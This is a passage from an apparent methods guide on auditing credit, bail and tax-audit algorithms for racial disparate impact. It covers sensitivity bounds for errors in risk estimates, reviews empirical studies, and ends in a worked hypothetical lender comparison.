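In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version of their paper, Jung and colleagues drop the hidden factor. The auditor specifies only ε, the largest plausible average gap between true and estimated risk, whatever its cause. With Rᵢ as applicant i's true risk and R̂ᵢ as the estimate, the method finds the smallest and largest values of β, the gap in approval rates from the linear risk-adjusted regression, subject to three constraints:

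- (1/n) Σ |Rᵢ − R̂ᵢ| ≤ ε, where n is the number of applicants
- in each group, the average of Rᵢ among approved applicants equals the observed repayment rate of that group's borrowers
- every Rᵢ lies between 0 and 1

The second constraint makes the bounds much more useful. If 90% of group 1's borrowers repaid, their true risks must average about 90%, so the method discards any set of risks that would have produced a different repayment rate. The risk estimates for individual borrowers can still be wrong in ways that cancel out.

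In the New York analysis, Jung and colleagues used the average estimated risk of the people frisked in each group in place of the observed rate. This makes the bounds equal the original estimate when ε is zero. The average estimated risk and the observed rate can differ if the risk model leaves out group membership, so an auditor should compare them before substituting one for the other.

### From a million unknown risks to a few thresholds

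Jung and colleagues avoid searching through every possible combination of applicants' true risks by using the earlier formula for β, which combines the groups' approval rates, their average risks and the slope γ. The auditor gets the approval rates and the average risk of approved applicants from the records. If the auditor also picks an average risk for the refused applicants in each group, only the variance of risk within the groups can still change, and this variance determines the slope. The largest and smallest possible gaps then come from the smallest and largest possible variances.

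To make the spread as narrow as possible, the algorithm raises estimates below a lower threshold to that threshold and reduces estimates above an upper threshold to that threshold. It does this separately for approved and refused applicants in each group. The distance between the two thresholds is the same in every case, so the algorithm only has to search for one number. To make the spread as wide as possible, it moves the lowest estimates towards 0 and the highest towards 1 until it has used up the permitted error.

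The algorithm repeats this over a grid of possible average risks for the refused applicants. Computing bounds for 100 values of ε took a few seconds on data with three racial groups and more than a million stops.

The earlier example of a misleading straight line shows how the search works and a weakness of the bounds. The regression showed a 29-point gap against group B. Half of group W had an 80% chance of repaying and half had a 50% chance. The algorithm can move these risks to about 74.5% and 55.5% without changing W's average, which raises the slope from 1.30 to 2.05. Since the groups' average risks differ by 0.39, risk now accounts for 2.05 × 0.39 = 0.80 of the difference in approval rates. That is the whole difference, so the estimated gap disappears.

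This moves half of all applicants by about 5.5 points, an average error of 2.8 points. An auditor could therefore report that the finding withstands average errors of up to 2.8 points, even though the estimates were exact and the gap was false. The bounds allow for errors in the risk estimates but rely on the assumption that approval rates follow a straight line. An auditor should calculate them only after checking that a line fits the approval rates reasonably well.

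The bounds can also become infinite when ε is large enough for everyone in each group to have the same risk, because the regression then has no variation from which to estimate a slope. This is most likely when the risk estimates are close together.

### New York, citywide and by precinct

Only about 1.7% of the pedestrians whom New York police stopped were carrying a weapon, so even small errors in estimated risk are large in relative terms. Jung and colleagues used an ε of 0.7 percentage points, more than 40% of the average risk, as their benchmark, based on a simulation of severe confounding. Even with errors of this size, they still found that officers citywide frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky white pedestrians.

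Jung and colleagues also analysed three sets of precincts separately, in case officers in some neighbourhoods had fewer resources and frisked only the riskiest people they stopped. The results were weaker within these sets. In the precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not white, an ε of 0.7 points meant that the true disparity could run in the opposite direction or be about ten times as large as the estimate.

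The small number of white pedestrians probably explains much of this. The limit applies to the average error over everyone stopped, and white people made up at most 3% of the stops in those precincts. If all the error were in their estimates, those estimates could be wrong by an average of 0.7 / 0.03, or about 23 points. The limit allows errors that large, though they are implausible because only 2.7% of the white people stopped citywide were estimated to be carrying a weapon.

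An auditor can exclude such extreme cases by setting limits for each individual. The method requires only that these limits never fall as estimated risk rises. For example, a lender's auditor could specify that no applicant's true risk differs from the estimate by more than 10 points. These limits matter most when one group has few applicants.

### Why they rejected other sensitivity analyses

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's popular sensitivity analysis for linear regression uses two parameters. Here, it would estimate how the gap changes when the analyst adds true risk to a regression that already contains estimated risk. Jung and colleagues instead want the gap from a regression on true risk alone. The two gaps are equal only if estimated risk is unrelated to decisions once true risk is known, which is unlikely when decision makers give some factor too much weight.

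For example, officers who overreact to furtive movements frisk many people who make them but seldom find weapons. A model fitted to those frisks gives such people low risk estimates. Among people with the same true risk, those with lower estimates are then more likely to have made furtive movements, and so to be frisked. Estimated risk still helps predict the decision when true risk is held fixed, so the analysis would measure something other than intended in exactly the cases where disparate impact is a concern.

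Other methods use one parameter but limit the odds ratio between true and estimated risk for every individual. A few extreme errors can make that limit very large. If the estimate for one person is 1% and the true risk is 90%, the odds differ by a factor of almost 900, and the analyst has to allow the same difference for everyone else. Among 10,000 people, that error adds less than 0.01 percentage points to ε. Even a limit of 3 is loose for a lender, since it allows an applicant with an estimated 85% chance of repaying to have a true chance anywhere from 65% to 94%.

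Newer methods avoid this problem by limiting the average squared error instead. But Jung and colleagues say these methods would not give the narrowest possible bounds on the risk-adjusted gap. They also object that methods with many parameters are hard to calibrate credibly, a criticism that applies to their own 2019 method. A single average error is easier to explain to a judge or a regulator, although it doesn't show where the errors occur.

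### Bounds based on how refused applicants differ

Another approach assumes a limit on how much outcomes differ between people who were approved and people who were refused. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, revised 2024) sets this limit for each kind of file. Suppose loan officers approve 60% of applicants with a certain file, and 90% of those borrowers repay. If the auditor assumes that between 80% and 90% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the average chance of repayment for everyone with that file is between 86% and 90%.

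Evidence can help set limits on the error. Default on other credit products can stand in for default on the loan a person didn't get, and random assignment of cases to decision makers can also narrow the range. Rambachan and colleagues argue that it is hard to judge how hidden factors influenced past decisions, especially when several parties were involved, as with a loan that the bank must offer and the applicant must accept.

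They used the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden confounding suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applications than for lower-income ones. They calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden confounding at which this difference could disappear, so that readers could judge whether that much was plausible. Changing the assumptions also substantially changed which applicants the models classed as low or high risk.

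This approach bounds a score's accuracy in each group, whereas risk-adjusted regression compares decisions across groups at equal risk. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of file must have some chance of approval, so it doesn't suit software that always refuses certain files unless staff often override those refusals.

An auditor should bound the difference between groups directly rather than subtract separate bounds for each group. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) does this for true positive rates, where a group's rate is the share selected by the system among members who would benefit from an intervention. It considers all the combinations of rates that the groups could have at the same time. If one group's rate lies between 70% and 80% and the other's between 60% and 75%, subtracting the separate bounds gives a gap between −5 and 20 points.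 The actual range is narrower if the same error would raise or lower both rates together.

### Choosing ε for software

Nobody can observe an individual's true risk, so ε has to come from judgement and indirect checks. An auditor of software should estimate the error separately for approved and refused applicants and then combine the two:

ε = (share approved × average error if approved) + (share refused × average error if refused)

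Suppose a lender refuses 40% of applicants. The auditor has repayment records for the other 60% and thinks the risk estimates for them are off by about 1 point on average. The estimates for refused applicants are extrapolated, so the auditor allows for an average error of 10 points. The average error across all applicants is then ε = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 points. Using the 1-point error for everyone would make the bounds far too narrow.

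The earlier check of raising the cutoff on paper is a good way to estimate the second error. In that example, the model was wrong by 5 points just beyond its data, and the error could easily be larger further down. The auditor should treat 5 points as a minimum, because comparing group averages misses individual errors that cancel out.

Grossman and colleagues used a different benchmark for police searches in California: the error that resulted when they left the suspected offence behind each stop out of the risk model. For several agencies, the estimated disparities remained even with errors of that size. An auditor of a lender could similarly refit the model without the credit-bureau score and measure how far the estimates move on average. This is a good benchmark when the lender has withheld an input. When the auditor has all the inputs, the cutoff check is better because extrapolation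 is the main problem.

The same extrapolation error in both groups can still produce a false gap. Suppose the software refuses 25% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, and the model overstates every refused applicant's chance of repaying by 10 points. This adds 2.5 points to group 0's average and 6 points to group 1's, which overstates group 1's reliability relative to group 0's by 3.5 points. If the slope is about 2, the regression will show a false gap of about 7 points against group 1. An auditor should look closely at extrapolation whenever the software refuses one group much more often than the other.

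For software with a sharp cutoff, a line may fit so badly that the published bounds are of little use. The auditor can then vary the risk estimates directly, for example by lowering those of group 1's refused applicants by 2, 4, 6 points and so on, and comparing approval rates within narrow risk bands each time. This covers only the errors the auditor tries, so it lacks the optimisation's strict guarantee, but it keeps the auditor from mistaking the jump at the cutoff for discrimination.

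### Errors that ε does not cover

If the recorded outcome is wrong, a larger ε may not help, because the method holds the average risk of people with known outcomes at the recorded rate. This limits the bounds as a safeguard against biased outcome records, which is one purpose Grossman and colleagues propose for them. Suppose police detect 30% of offences by released defendants, and the records show that 6% were arrested. The true rate would be 20%, but the constraint would keep the average at 6% however large ε is. An auditor who suspects such errors should first correct the outcomes using a range of assumed detection rates for each group, then calculate separate bounds for each assumption.

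The bound ε also does not cover a mistake about the lender's objective. If the lender's legitimate aim is profit rather than repayment, the auditor has to bound the error in expected profit instead.

The bounds also can't show why a gap exists. In the simulation where officers ignored race, frisk rates still differed by race at equal risk, so bounds that excluded equal rates would have been correct even though there was no disparate treatment.

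### Reporting the smallest error that overturns a finding

Because a reader may not accept the auditor's choice of ε, the auditor can calculate bounds for a range of values and report the smallest ε at which the finding could disappear. The free R package *rar* does the calculation. Its `sens()` function takes each person's group, decision and estimated risk, along with the comparison group and the largest ε to try.

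The package's documentation includes an example with 1,000 simulated people in two groups, a and b. By construction, members of group b are 10 percentage points more likely to be frisked than members of group a with the same risk. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| ε | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.1 |
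| 3.3 | 1.9 | 17.8 |
| 4.4 | −1.1 | 20.7 |
| 10 | −15.1 | 35.4 |

The smallest possible gap reaches zero between the rows for 3.3 and 4.4, at an ε of about 4 points. The auditor could report that officers frisked group b 10.2 points more often at equal estimated risk, and that it would take an average error of about 4 points to account for the gap. Beyond that point, the data can't rule out equal treatment if the risk estimates could have an average error that large, but the gap can still be real, as it is in this example.

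A reader needs benchmarks to compare the 4 points with. The finding is fairly secure if hiding the most important input changes the estimates by 1 point on average and the cutoff check suggests an ε of no more than 2, but not if the checks suggest 5 points. The auditor should fix the benchmarks before calculating the bounds, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

Zero may also be the wrong threshold for the gap. If only gaps of at least 5 points matter in practice, the finding in the example no longer holds once ε reaches about 2.1 points.

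These figures don't include sampling error. Jung and colleagues account for it by recalculating the bounds on 1,000 random resamples of the data and adding a confidence interval around them. The auditor can then report the ε at which the lower end of that interval reaches zero, which will be smaller than the ε from the bounds alone.

An audit that finds no gap needs the same analysis, because errors in the risk estimates can hide discrimination as well as create false signs of it. The auditor should report the smallest ε at which a gap large enough to matter becomes possible. In the simulated data, the bounds widen by about 2.5 points in each direction for every point of ε. If they did the same around an estimated gap of zero, an average error of 2 points could hide a 5-point gap against either group.

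## What audits of credit, bail and tax systems have found

Researchers have applied these tests, or closely related ones, to mortgages, short-term loans, bail and tax audits, using confidential records that most outside auditors could not get. Software made some of the decisions, and staff made the final decision in others. The studies also differ in what they accept as a legitimate reason for a disparity, which explains some of their disagreement.

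### Mortgage rates after adjusting for default risk

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, take over the risk that borrowers will default. They charge lenders for this according to a schedule based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this pricing to measure risk. A lender pays the same for the default risk of any two borrowers in the same category, so creditworthiness can't justify charging one of them a higher rate. Bartlett and colleagues treat creditworthiness as the only lawful reason for a racial difference in rates.

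Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest than other borrowers of equal risk on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $158 a year. They estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at $765 million a year in the 2019 version of the paper, and at over $450 million in the version published in 2022.

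Automation did not remove the rate disparities. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, disparities at FinTech lenders, which process applications largely online, were similar to those at other lenders. On some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), they were smaller than at other lenders. Bartlett and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that algorithms charge more where lenders face less competition. A lender can do this without knowing anyone's race, so the rate gap is weak evidence of disparate treatment. Bartlett and colleagues say that such pricing is not illegal in itself but must not result in discrimination, which is a disparate-impact standard.

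To repeat the test, an auditor needs each borrower's race, credit score, loan-to-value ratio and interest rate. The public mortgage records don't include credit scores. The auditor should also collect upfront charges, because borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate.

### Mortgage approvals and underwriting software

Bartlett and colleagues also estimated that discrimination caused between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections of minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in FinTech lenders' approval decisions. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) estimate denial gaps of 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with the 7 to 10 points they report from the published version of Bartlett and colleagues' study.

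The study used nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, from the confidential version of the data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders had run every application through one of three government-related underwriting systems. Each system recommends for or against approval without using race or neighbourhood, but an underwriter at the lender makes the final decision. An auditor can therefore compare the software's recommendations with the underwriters' decisions. The table shows how much more often lenders denied minority applicants than white applicants, in percentage points.

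| Held constant | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender and other factors | 2 | 1 |

If lenders had followed the software, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points, about as large as the gap in the lenders' own decisions. The software produced this gap because Black applicants had lower credit scores (by about 40 points on average) and more debt relative to their income and to the home's value.

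The estimates differ mainly because Bartlett and colleagues do not adjust their approval estimates for credit scores and other important underwriting factors. When Bhutta and colleagues used only the variables that lenders had reported before 2018, they too could explain little of the gap. Bhutta and colleagues also have a different aim, which is to test whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently because of race, so they control for everything they can, including the lender. The small gap they find is therefore informative about disparate treatment, but because of included-variable bias, it does not show that the lenders' criteria were justified.

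The remaining 2 points could come from factors missing from the data, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues checked this using the software's recommendations. Since the software can't use race, any racial gap in its recommendations among applicants with the same recorded characteristics must come from other information it uses. The software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than similar white applicants, with almost no gap for Hispanic or Asian applicants.

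They then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how often it denied white applicants with given characteristics. Suppose that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, 10% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants have little in savings. A lender that ignores savings denies both groups equally often. A lender that denies half of the people with little savings raises its denial rate by 5 percentage points for white applicants and 7.5 for Black applicants, a gap of 2.5 points. If it denies all of them, the gap is 5 points. Stricter lenders should therefore have larger gaps even if they apply the same rule to everyone.

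The data fit this pattern. Across the lenders, strictness and the unexplained gap had a correlation of 0.65 when the gap concerned Asian applicants, 0.63 when it concerned Black applicants and 0.5 when it concerned Hispanic applicants. The least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders did not seem to attract riskier applicants. In a smaller sample of 48 lenders, borrowers from the stricter ones fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that the extra requirements reduced risk.

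Bhutta and colleagues conclude that missing risk factors explain at least part of the gap, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. A lender that often overrides the software also has more opportunities to treat people differently. Underwriters were more likely to deny minority applicants whom the software had recommended for approval, and to approve white applicants whom it had not. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Minority applicants may have had more trouble documenting their finances, or staff may have given them less help. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Bhutta and colleagues found evidence that minority borrowers received worse service. An auditor looking for disparate treatment at a mortgage lender should therefore examine how staff handle paperwork as well as how the software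 scores applications.

The unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at FinTech lenders, where human prejudice should have had less influence. This conflicts with what Bartlett and colleagues found in earlier years using less detailed data.

Bhutta and colleagues chose not to use an outcome test because they had no data on the profit from each loan, and default is a poor substitute when the government covers most of the loss and borrowers of different races pay off their loans early at different rates. They also held credit scores constant, so their estimate excludes any disparity caused by errors in the scores. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines such errors as a possible source of disparity. An outside auditor would lack both the credit scores and the software's recommendations, because the public data omit them. Fannie Mae lists the factors its system considers but does not publish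 the algorithm.

### A British lender that rewarded short-term results

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) could use an outcome test in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* because, unlike Bhutta and colleagues, they had a record of the money each borrower brought the lender. They studied a British company that makes small, short-term loans at interest rates averaging about 600%. Its loan examiners had discretion to approve or refuse first-time applicants whose credit scores were above a minimum, but they could not change the interest rate or any other terms.

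The branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so chance determined whether an applicant got a lenient or strict examiner. As with lenient and strict judges, this makes it possible to measure the results for marginal applicants. Dobbie and colleagues measured long-run profit as a borrower's total payments during the study period minus the total the company lent them, including on later loans. The marginal immigrant borrower brought in £570 more profit than the marginal native-born borrower, and the marginal older borrower £347 more than the marginal younger one. Profit did not differ between marginal men and women. Simple averages suggested much less bias, so an auditor who didn't know which examiner handled each application would have underestimated it.

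Dobbie and colleagues trace these gaps to the examiners' pay rather than to prejudice against immigrants and older people. Examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. Most of the company's profit came later, when borrowers in good standing topped up their loans or took out new ones.

Suppose one applicant has a 10% chance of early default and would bring in £200 over two years, while another has a 20% chance but would bring in £700. An examiner who accepts no more than a 15% chance of early default approves only the first. Immigrants and older applicants were more often like the second applicant, in that they were more likely to default early than other borrowers with the same expected long-run profit, perhaps because their incomes were less steady.

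When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the outcome test with early default as the outcome, the bias against both groups disappeared. An auditor who judged the examiners by early default, as their bonus scheme did, would therefore have cleared them. Prejudice or false stereotypes would not easily explain this result, but accurate statistical discrimination could, because an examiner who correctly used nationality to predict early default would also pass this test. The study explains why the company lost profitable customers, but it does not prove that examiners ignored nationality or age.

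The human examiners' decisions closely matched those of a data-based rule designed to minimise early default, so software with the same objective would probably make similar choices. Dobbie and colleagues also simulated a machine-learning rule that ranked applicants by predicted long-run profit. It removed the bias and raised profit per applicant by about 61% among marginal applicants and by over 21% overall. The extra profit comes from people borrowing repeatedly at very high interest rates, so it does not show whether applicants would have been better off.

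An outsider trying to repeat this audit would need every borrower's payment history, a record of which examiner was assigned to each application, and the terms of the bonus. Even Dobbie and colleagues could not publish the exact terms, for confidentiality reasons.

### A bail algorithm built from New York records

Court records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) dealt with this by using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which the courts had assigned more or less at random among 268 judges. They built their own algorithm, which no court used, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They trained it on released defendants and left out race, ethnicity and sex. It recommended releasing everyone below a single risk cutoff, which they set to match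 the city's actual release rate of 73%.

They compared white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, which is an alternative to comparing defendants of equal risk. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each judge and race, calculate the share of defendants released and the share of those who committed misconduct.
2. Calculate the share of released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released.
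3. Plot these shares against the judges' release rates, and extend the curves to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody.
4. Use the estimates for that judge to work out how the algorithm treats defendants who would commit misconduct and those who would not.

The estimates for the hypothetical judge were as follows.

| Share of all defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 34.6% | 43.6% |
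| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

The algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants who would commit misconduct, but 49% of such Black defendants (the second row divided by the first). Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the disparity came from leniency towards white defendants who would commit it. The weighted average of the two gaps was 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the overall difference in recommended release rates. A simpler model, similar to a widely used bail tool, gave a gap of 6.7 points.

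Missing outcomes made little difference here. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimated gap by 1.2 points.

In separate work, Arnold and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the racial difference in the city's judges' release rates remained among defendants who would behave the same way if released. A 2020 version of that work attributed this part to "racial discrimination", while the published 2022 version attributed it to "disparate impact". The later term also fits the algorithm better, because the algorithm did not use race and applied one cutoff to everyone. The measured gap is also open to the infra-marginality objection that Grossman and colleagues raise, because misconduct rates differed between the groups.

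In a follow-up, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced such gaps to the information the algorithm receives. For a score that adds up weighted inputs, the racial gap among people who would behave the same way is

gap = d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + dₖwₖ

where w is an input's weight and d is the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way. Suppose Black defendants are 10 points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, and a conviction adds 12 points to the risk score. This input adds 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points to the gap. If missed court dates are 5 points more common and add 20 points to the score, they contribute another 1 point.

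Arnold and colleagues found racial differences of this kind in all 12 inputs they used, and nearly all of these differences raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants who would behave the same way. One possible cause is that police and prosecutors were harsher towards Black people in the past, which would make Black defendants' records exaggerate how likely they are to offend again.

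The proposed remedy is to subtract d from each input for Black defendants before fitting the model. This removed the gap, and the new model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The new model also corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, which on its own reduced the error by about 12.5%. The racial adjustment raised the error slightly.

The remedy also requires the algorithm to use race. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this could expose its users to a claim of disparate treatment, even though the conventional model, which produces the gap, does not use race.

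To reproduce the work, an auditor would need to know each case's judge and each defendant's race, criminal record and later conduct. The data are restricted, and Arnold and colleagues direct other researchers to a data-sharing agreement with the state's criminal justice agency. An auditor of a deployed tool would also need its actual recommendations, which the researchers did not have to obtain because they built the algorithm.

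### Tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects many tax returns for audit automatically. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. It estimates that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers.

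The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, then calculated the gap in two ways. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of 1,000 people who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and 1% of another 1,000 who each have a 20% chance.

- The first method weights each person by that probability. The estimated audit rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 0.6 points. This is correct if race makes no difference to audits among people with the same probability.
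- The second method fits a line through the two audit rates. The rate rises by 1 point as the probability rises from 20% to 80%, so the gap between a probability of zero and a probability of one is 1 / 0.6 = 1.7 points. This is correct if race accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of people.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if taxpayers with a higher estimated probability are audited more often than others of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues checked both conditions by matching some of the returns to North Carolina records in which people had stated their race.

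The disparity was concentrated among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. To find out whether differences in compliance explained this, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know how much tax people underreported whether or not the IRS had selected them. The agency conducts random audits for research, and they had nearly 72,000 of these. Lenders rarely have an equivalent. For each race and each level of underreporting, they could then calculate

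audit rate at that level = (share of audited returns at that level × overall audit rate) / share of all returns at that level

Suppose, for example, that a group's overall audit rate is 3%, and that some range of underreporting contains 10% of the group's returns and 20% of its audited returns. The audit rate within that range is then 0.20 × 3% / 0.10 = 6%. At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants.

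They then simulated four ways of selecting the same number of claimants. Two used the errors that the random audits had found, as if the IRS knew them in advance. The other two predicted the errors from information available before an audit.

| How the IRS selects returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting, known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
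| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Selecting tax returns for total underreporting instead of improperly claimed credits reverses the racial disparity in audits. Public documents describe the main audit selection system as a way of finding people who do not qualify for credits. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not meet the rules, possibly because an unmarried partner can't claim the other partner's child even when helping to support that child. The largest total underreporting came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

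Prediction errors made the disparity larger. Selecting on overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points if they were known in advance. Selecting on predicted overclaims raises the gap to 1.75, close to the actual 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues found one possible cause in the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims, which were missing information about the father more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

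The IRS could defend targeting overclaimed credits by citing cost. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other returns claiming this credit. Targeting total underreporting instead would raise the cost of the same number of audits nearly tenfold. But Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional underreported tax found would far exceed the extra cost. They also argue that Congress does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits.

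They consider disparate treatment unlikely among people claiming the credit, because selection is mostly automatic and does not use race. They do not rule it out among higher-income taxpayers, whose returns IRS employees may help select, but the gap in that group was much smaller, at 0.1 to 0.2 points.

An outside auditor would not have the individual returns or the random audits. Members of the research team received information about how the IRS selects returns, but the agency's rules limited what they could publish, so their explanation relies on simulated systems that use largely the same data as the real one.

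### Auditing without access

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe audits by outsiders who lack access to the developer's data. In an American disparate-impact employment case, the plaintiff may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. This could mean training a competitive model without that data, which the developer often protects as a trade secret.

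Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models to estimate the best accuracy achievable at each size of gap between the groups' selection rates. A formula then extends this estimate to models as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model is much less accurate than the formula's estimate for the same gap, a better alternative probably exists. The method requires a small sample of the training data, the approximate size of the model and the amount of data used to train it. They have tested it only on artificial data, and it can't show why a developer chose a particular model. They also note that lawyers seldom apply disparate-treatment law to automated systems because it is hard to attribute intent to a model.

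Access also affects how current the evidence is. Bhutta and colleagues draw their main results from mortgage applications in 2018 and 2019, Elzayn and colleagues from tax returns for 2014, and Arnold and colleagues from bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Although the final versions of all three papers came out in 2025, the systems in use in 2026 may behave differently from those they studied.

### Where the disparities came from

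| Decision | Main source identified | Use of a protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage rates | Uncertain, possibly higher prices where competition is weak | Not established |
| Mortgage approvals | Differences in recorded risk, and stricter standards at some lenders | Possible in the 1 to 2 points left unexplained |
| Short-term loans | An objective based on early default | Not established, but accurate statistical discrimination is possible |
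| Bail recommendations | Inputs that differ by race among people who would behave the same way | None, because the researchers left race out |
| Tax audits of people claiming the credit | An objective based on overclaimed credits, made worse by prediction errors | Unlikely, because selection does not use race |

The objective was the main source of the disparity in two of the five cases, and may also have been the main source in mortgage pricing. The data were the main source in the bail study and a secondary source in the tax study. Stricter cutoffs contributed to the gap in mortgage approvals. None of the researchers established that software had used a protected attribute.

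Five cases are too few to show how common such use is, and these five were unlikely to reveal it. The mortgage underwriting systems, the bail algorithm and the tax system all excluded race by design, so only the people working alongside them could have used race openly. None of these datasets would single out a lender that feeds race or sex into its own private model. To detect that, an auditor would have to obtain the model or its inputs.

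## What a result proves about disparate treatment

Even with the model, its inputs and reliable repayment records, an auditor may still not know whether the lender committed disparate treatment. A hypothetical lender with three possible systems shows how much the test results and the legal answer can differ.

### Three systems and one pool of applicants

A lender earns $250 when a borrower repays and loses $750 when one defaults, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying. It has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, the group whose treatment is in doubt. There are four types of applicant file, and applicants with the same type differ only by group.

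| File type | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 with a 60% chance |
| 2 | 200 with a 60% chance | 400 with an 80% chance |
| 3 | 500 with an 80% chance | None |
| 4 | 300 with a 95% chance | 200 with a 95% chance |

System 1 ignores group membership. It gives everyone with a type 2 file the average for that type:

(200 × 0.60 + 400 × 0.80) / 600 = 0.733

This is just below the cutoff, so the system refuses all 600. It approves types 3 and 4, making 800 loans to group A and 200 to group B.

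System 2 uses group membership and predicts accurately. It refuses the 200 group A applicants with type 2 files, approves the 400 group B applicants with files of the same type, and makes 800 loans to group A and 600 to group B.

System 3 makes the same decisions as System 1, but an earlier version of System 3 also used records of rent payments. These showed that the group B applicants with type 2 files had paid their rent on time and the group A applicants had not. An engineer who wanted fewer loans to go to group B removed those records.

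If the groups are races, Systems 2 and 3 commit disparate treatment and System 1 does not. The table shows what the tests find.

| Test | Systems 1 and 3 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose decision changes when the auditor changes their group | 0 | 600 |
| Group coefficient in an all-covariate regression | 0 | 53 points in favour of B |
| Approval rates, A and B | 80% and 20% | 80% and 60% |
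| Repayment rates, A and B | 85.6% and 95% | 85.6% and 85.0% |
| Repayment in the weakest approved file type, A and B | 80% and 95% | 80% and 80% |
| Robust outcome test | Double standard against B | Inconclusive |
| Average approval gap at equal true risk | 45 points against B | 0 |

### A double standard without disparate treatment

The robust test gives the correct result for System 1. Group B's share of applicants falls as the chance of repaying rises, from 67% to 44% to 40%, so the theorem behind the test applies. The system has a double standard because it approves group A applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and refuses group B applicants with the same chance.

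The 45-point gap has the same source. The groups have equal approval rates at 60% and at 95%. At 80%, the system approves all 500 group A applicants and none of the 400 from group B, a gap of 100 points. Those 900 people are 45% of all applicants, so the average gap is 45 points.

Neither result means that System 1 treated anyone differently because of their group. The system lacked the information needed to distinguish the reliable type 2 applicants from the others. A lender accused of using race could show the auditor the list of inputs, then change the group on every file and get the same 2,000 decisions.

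The 45-point figure also depends on the auditor knowing everyone's true risk. Nobody with a type 2 file has ever had a loan from this lender, so an auditor can't tell from its records that the two groups differ. Without outside evidence, the auditor might use the system's own estimate of 0.733 and compare people with equal scores, which would show no gap.

The borrowed scores look fairly accurate. They are 13.3 points too high for 200 people, 6.7 points too low for 400, and exactly right for everyone else:

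(200 × 13.3 + 400 × 6.7) / 2,000 = 2.7 points

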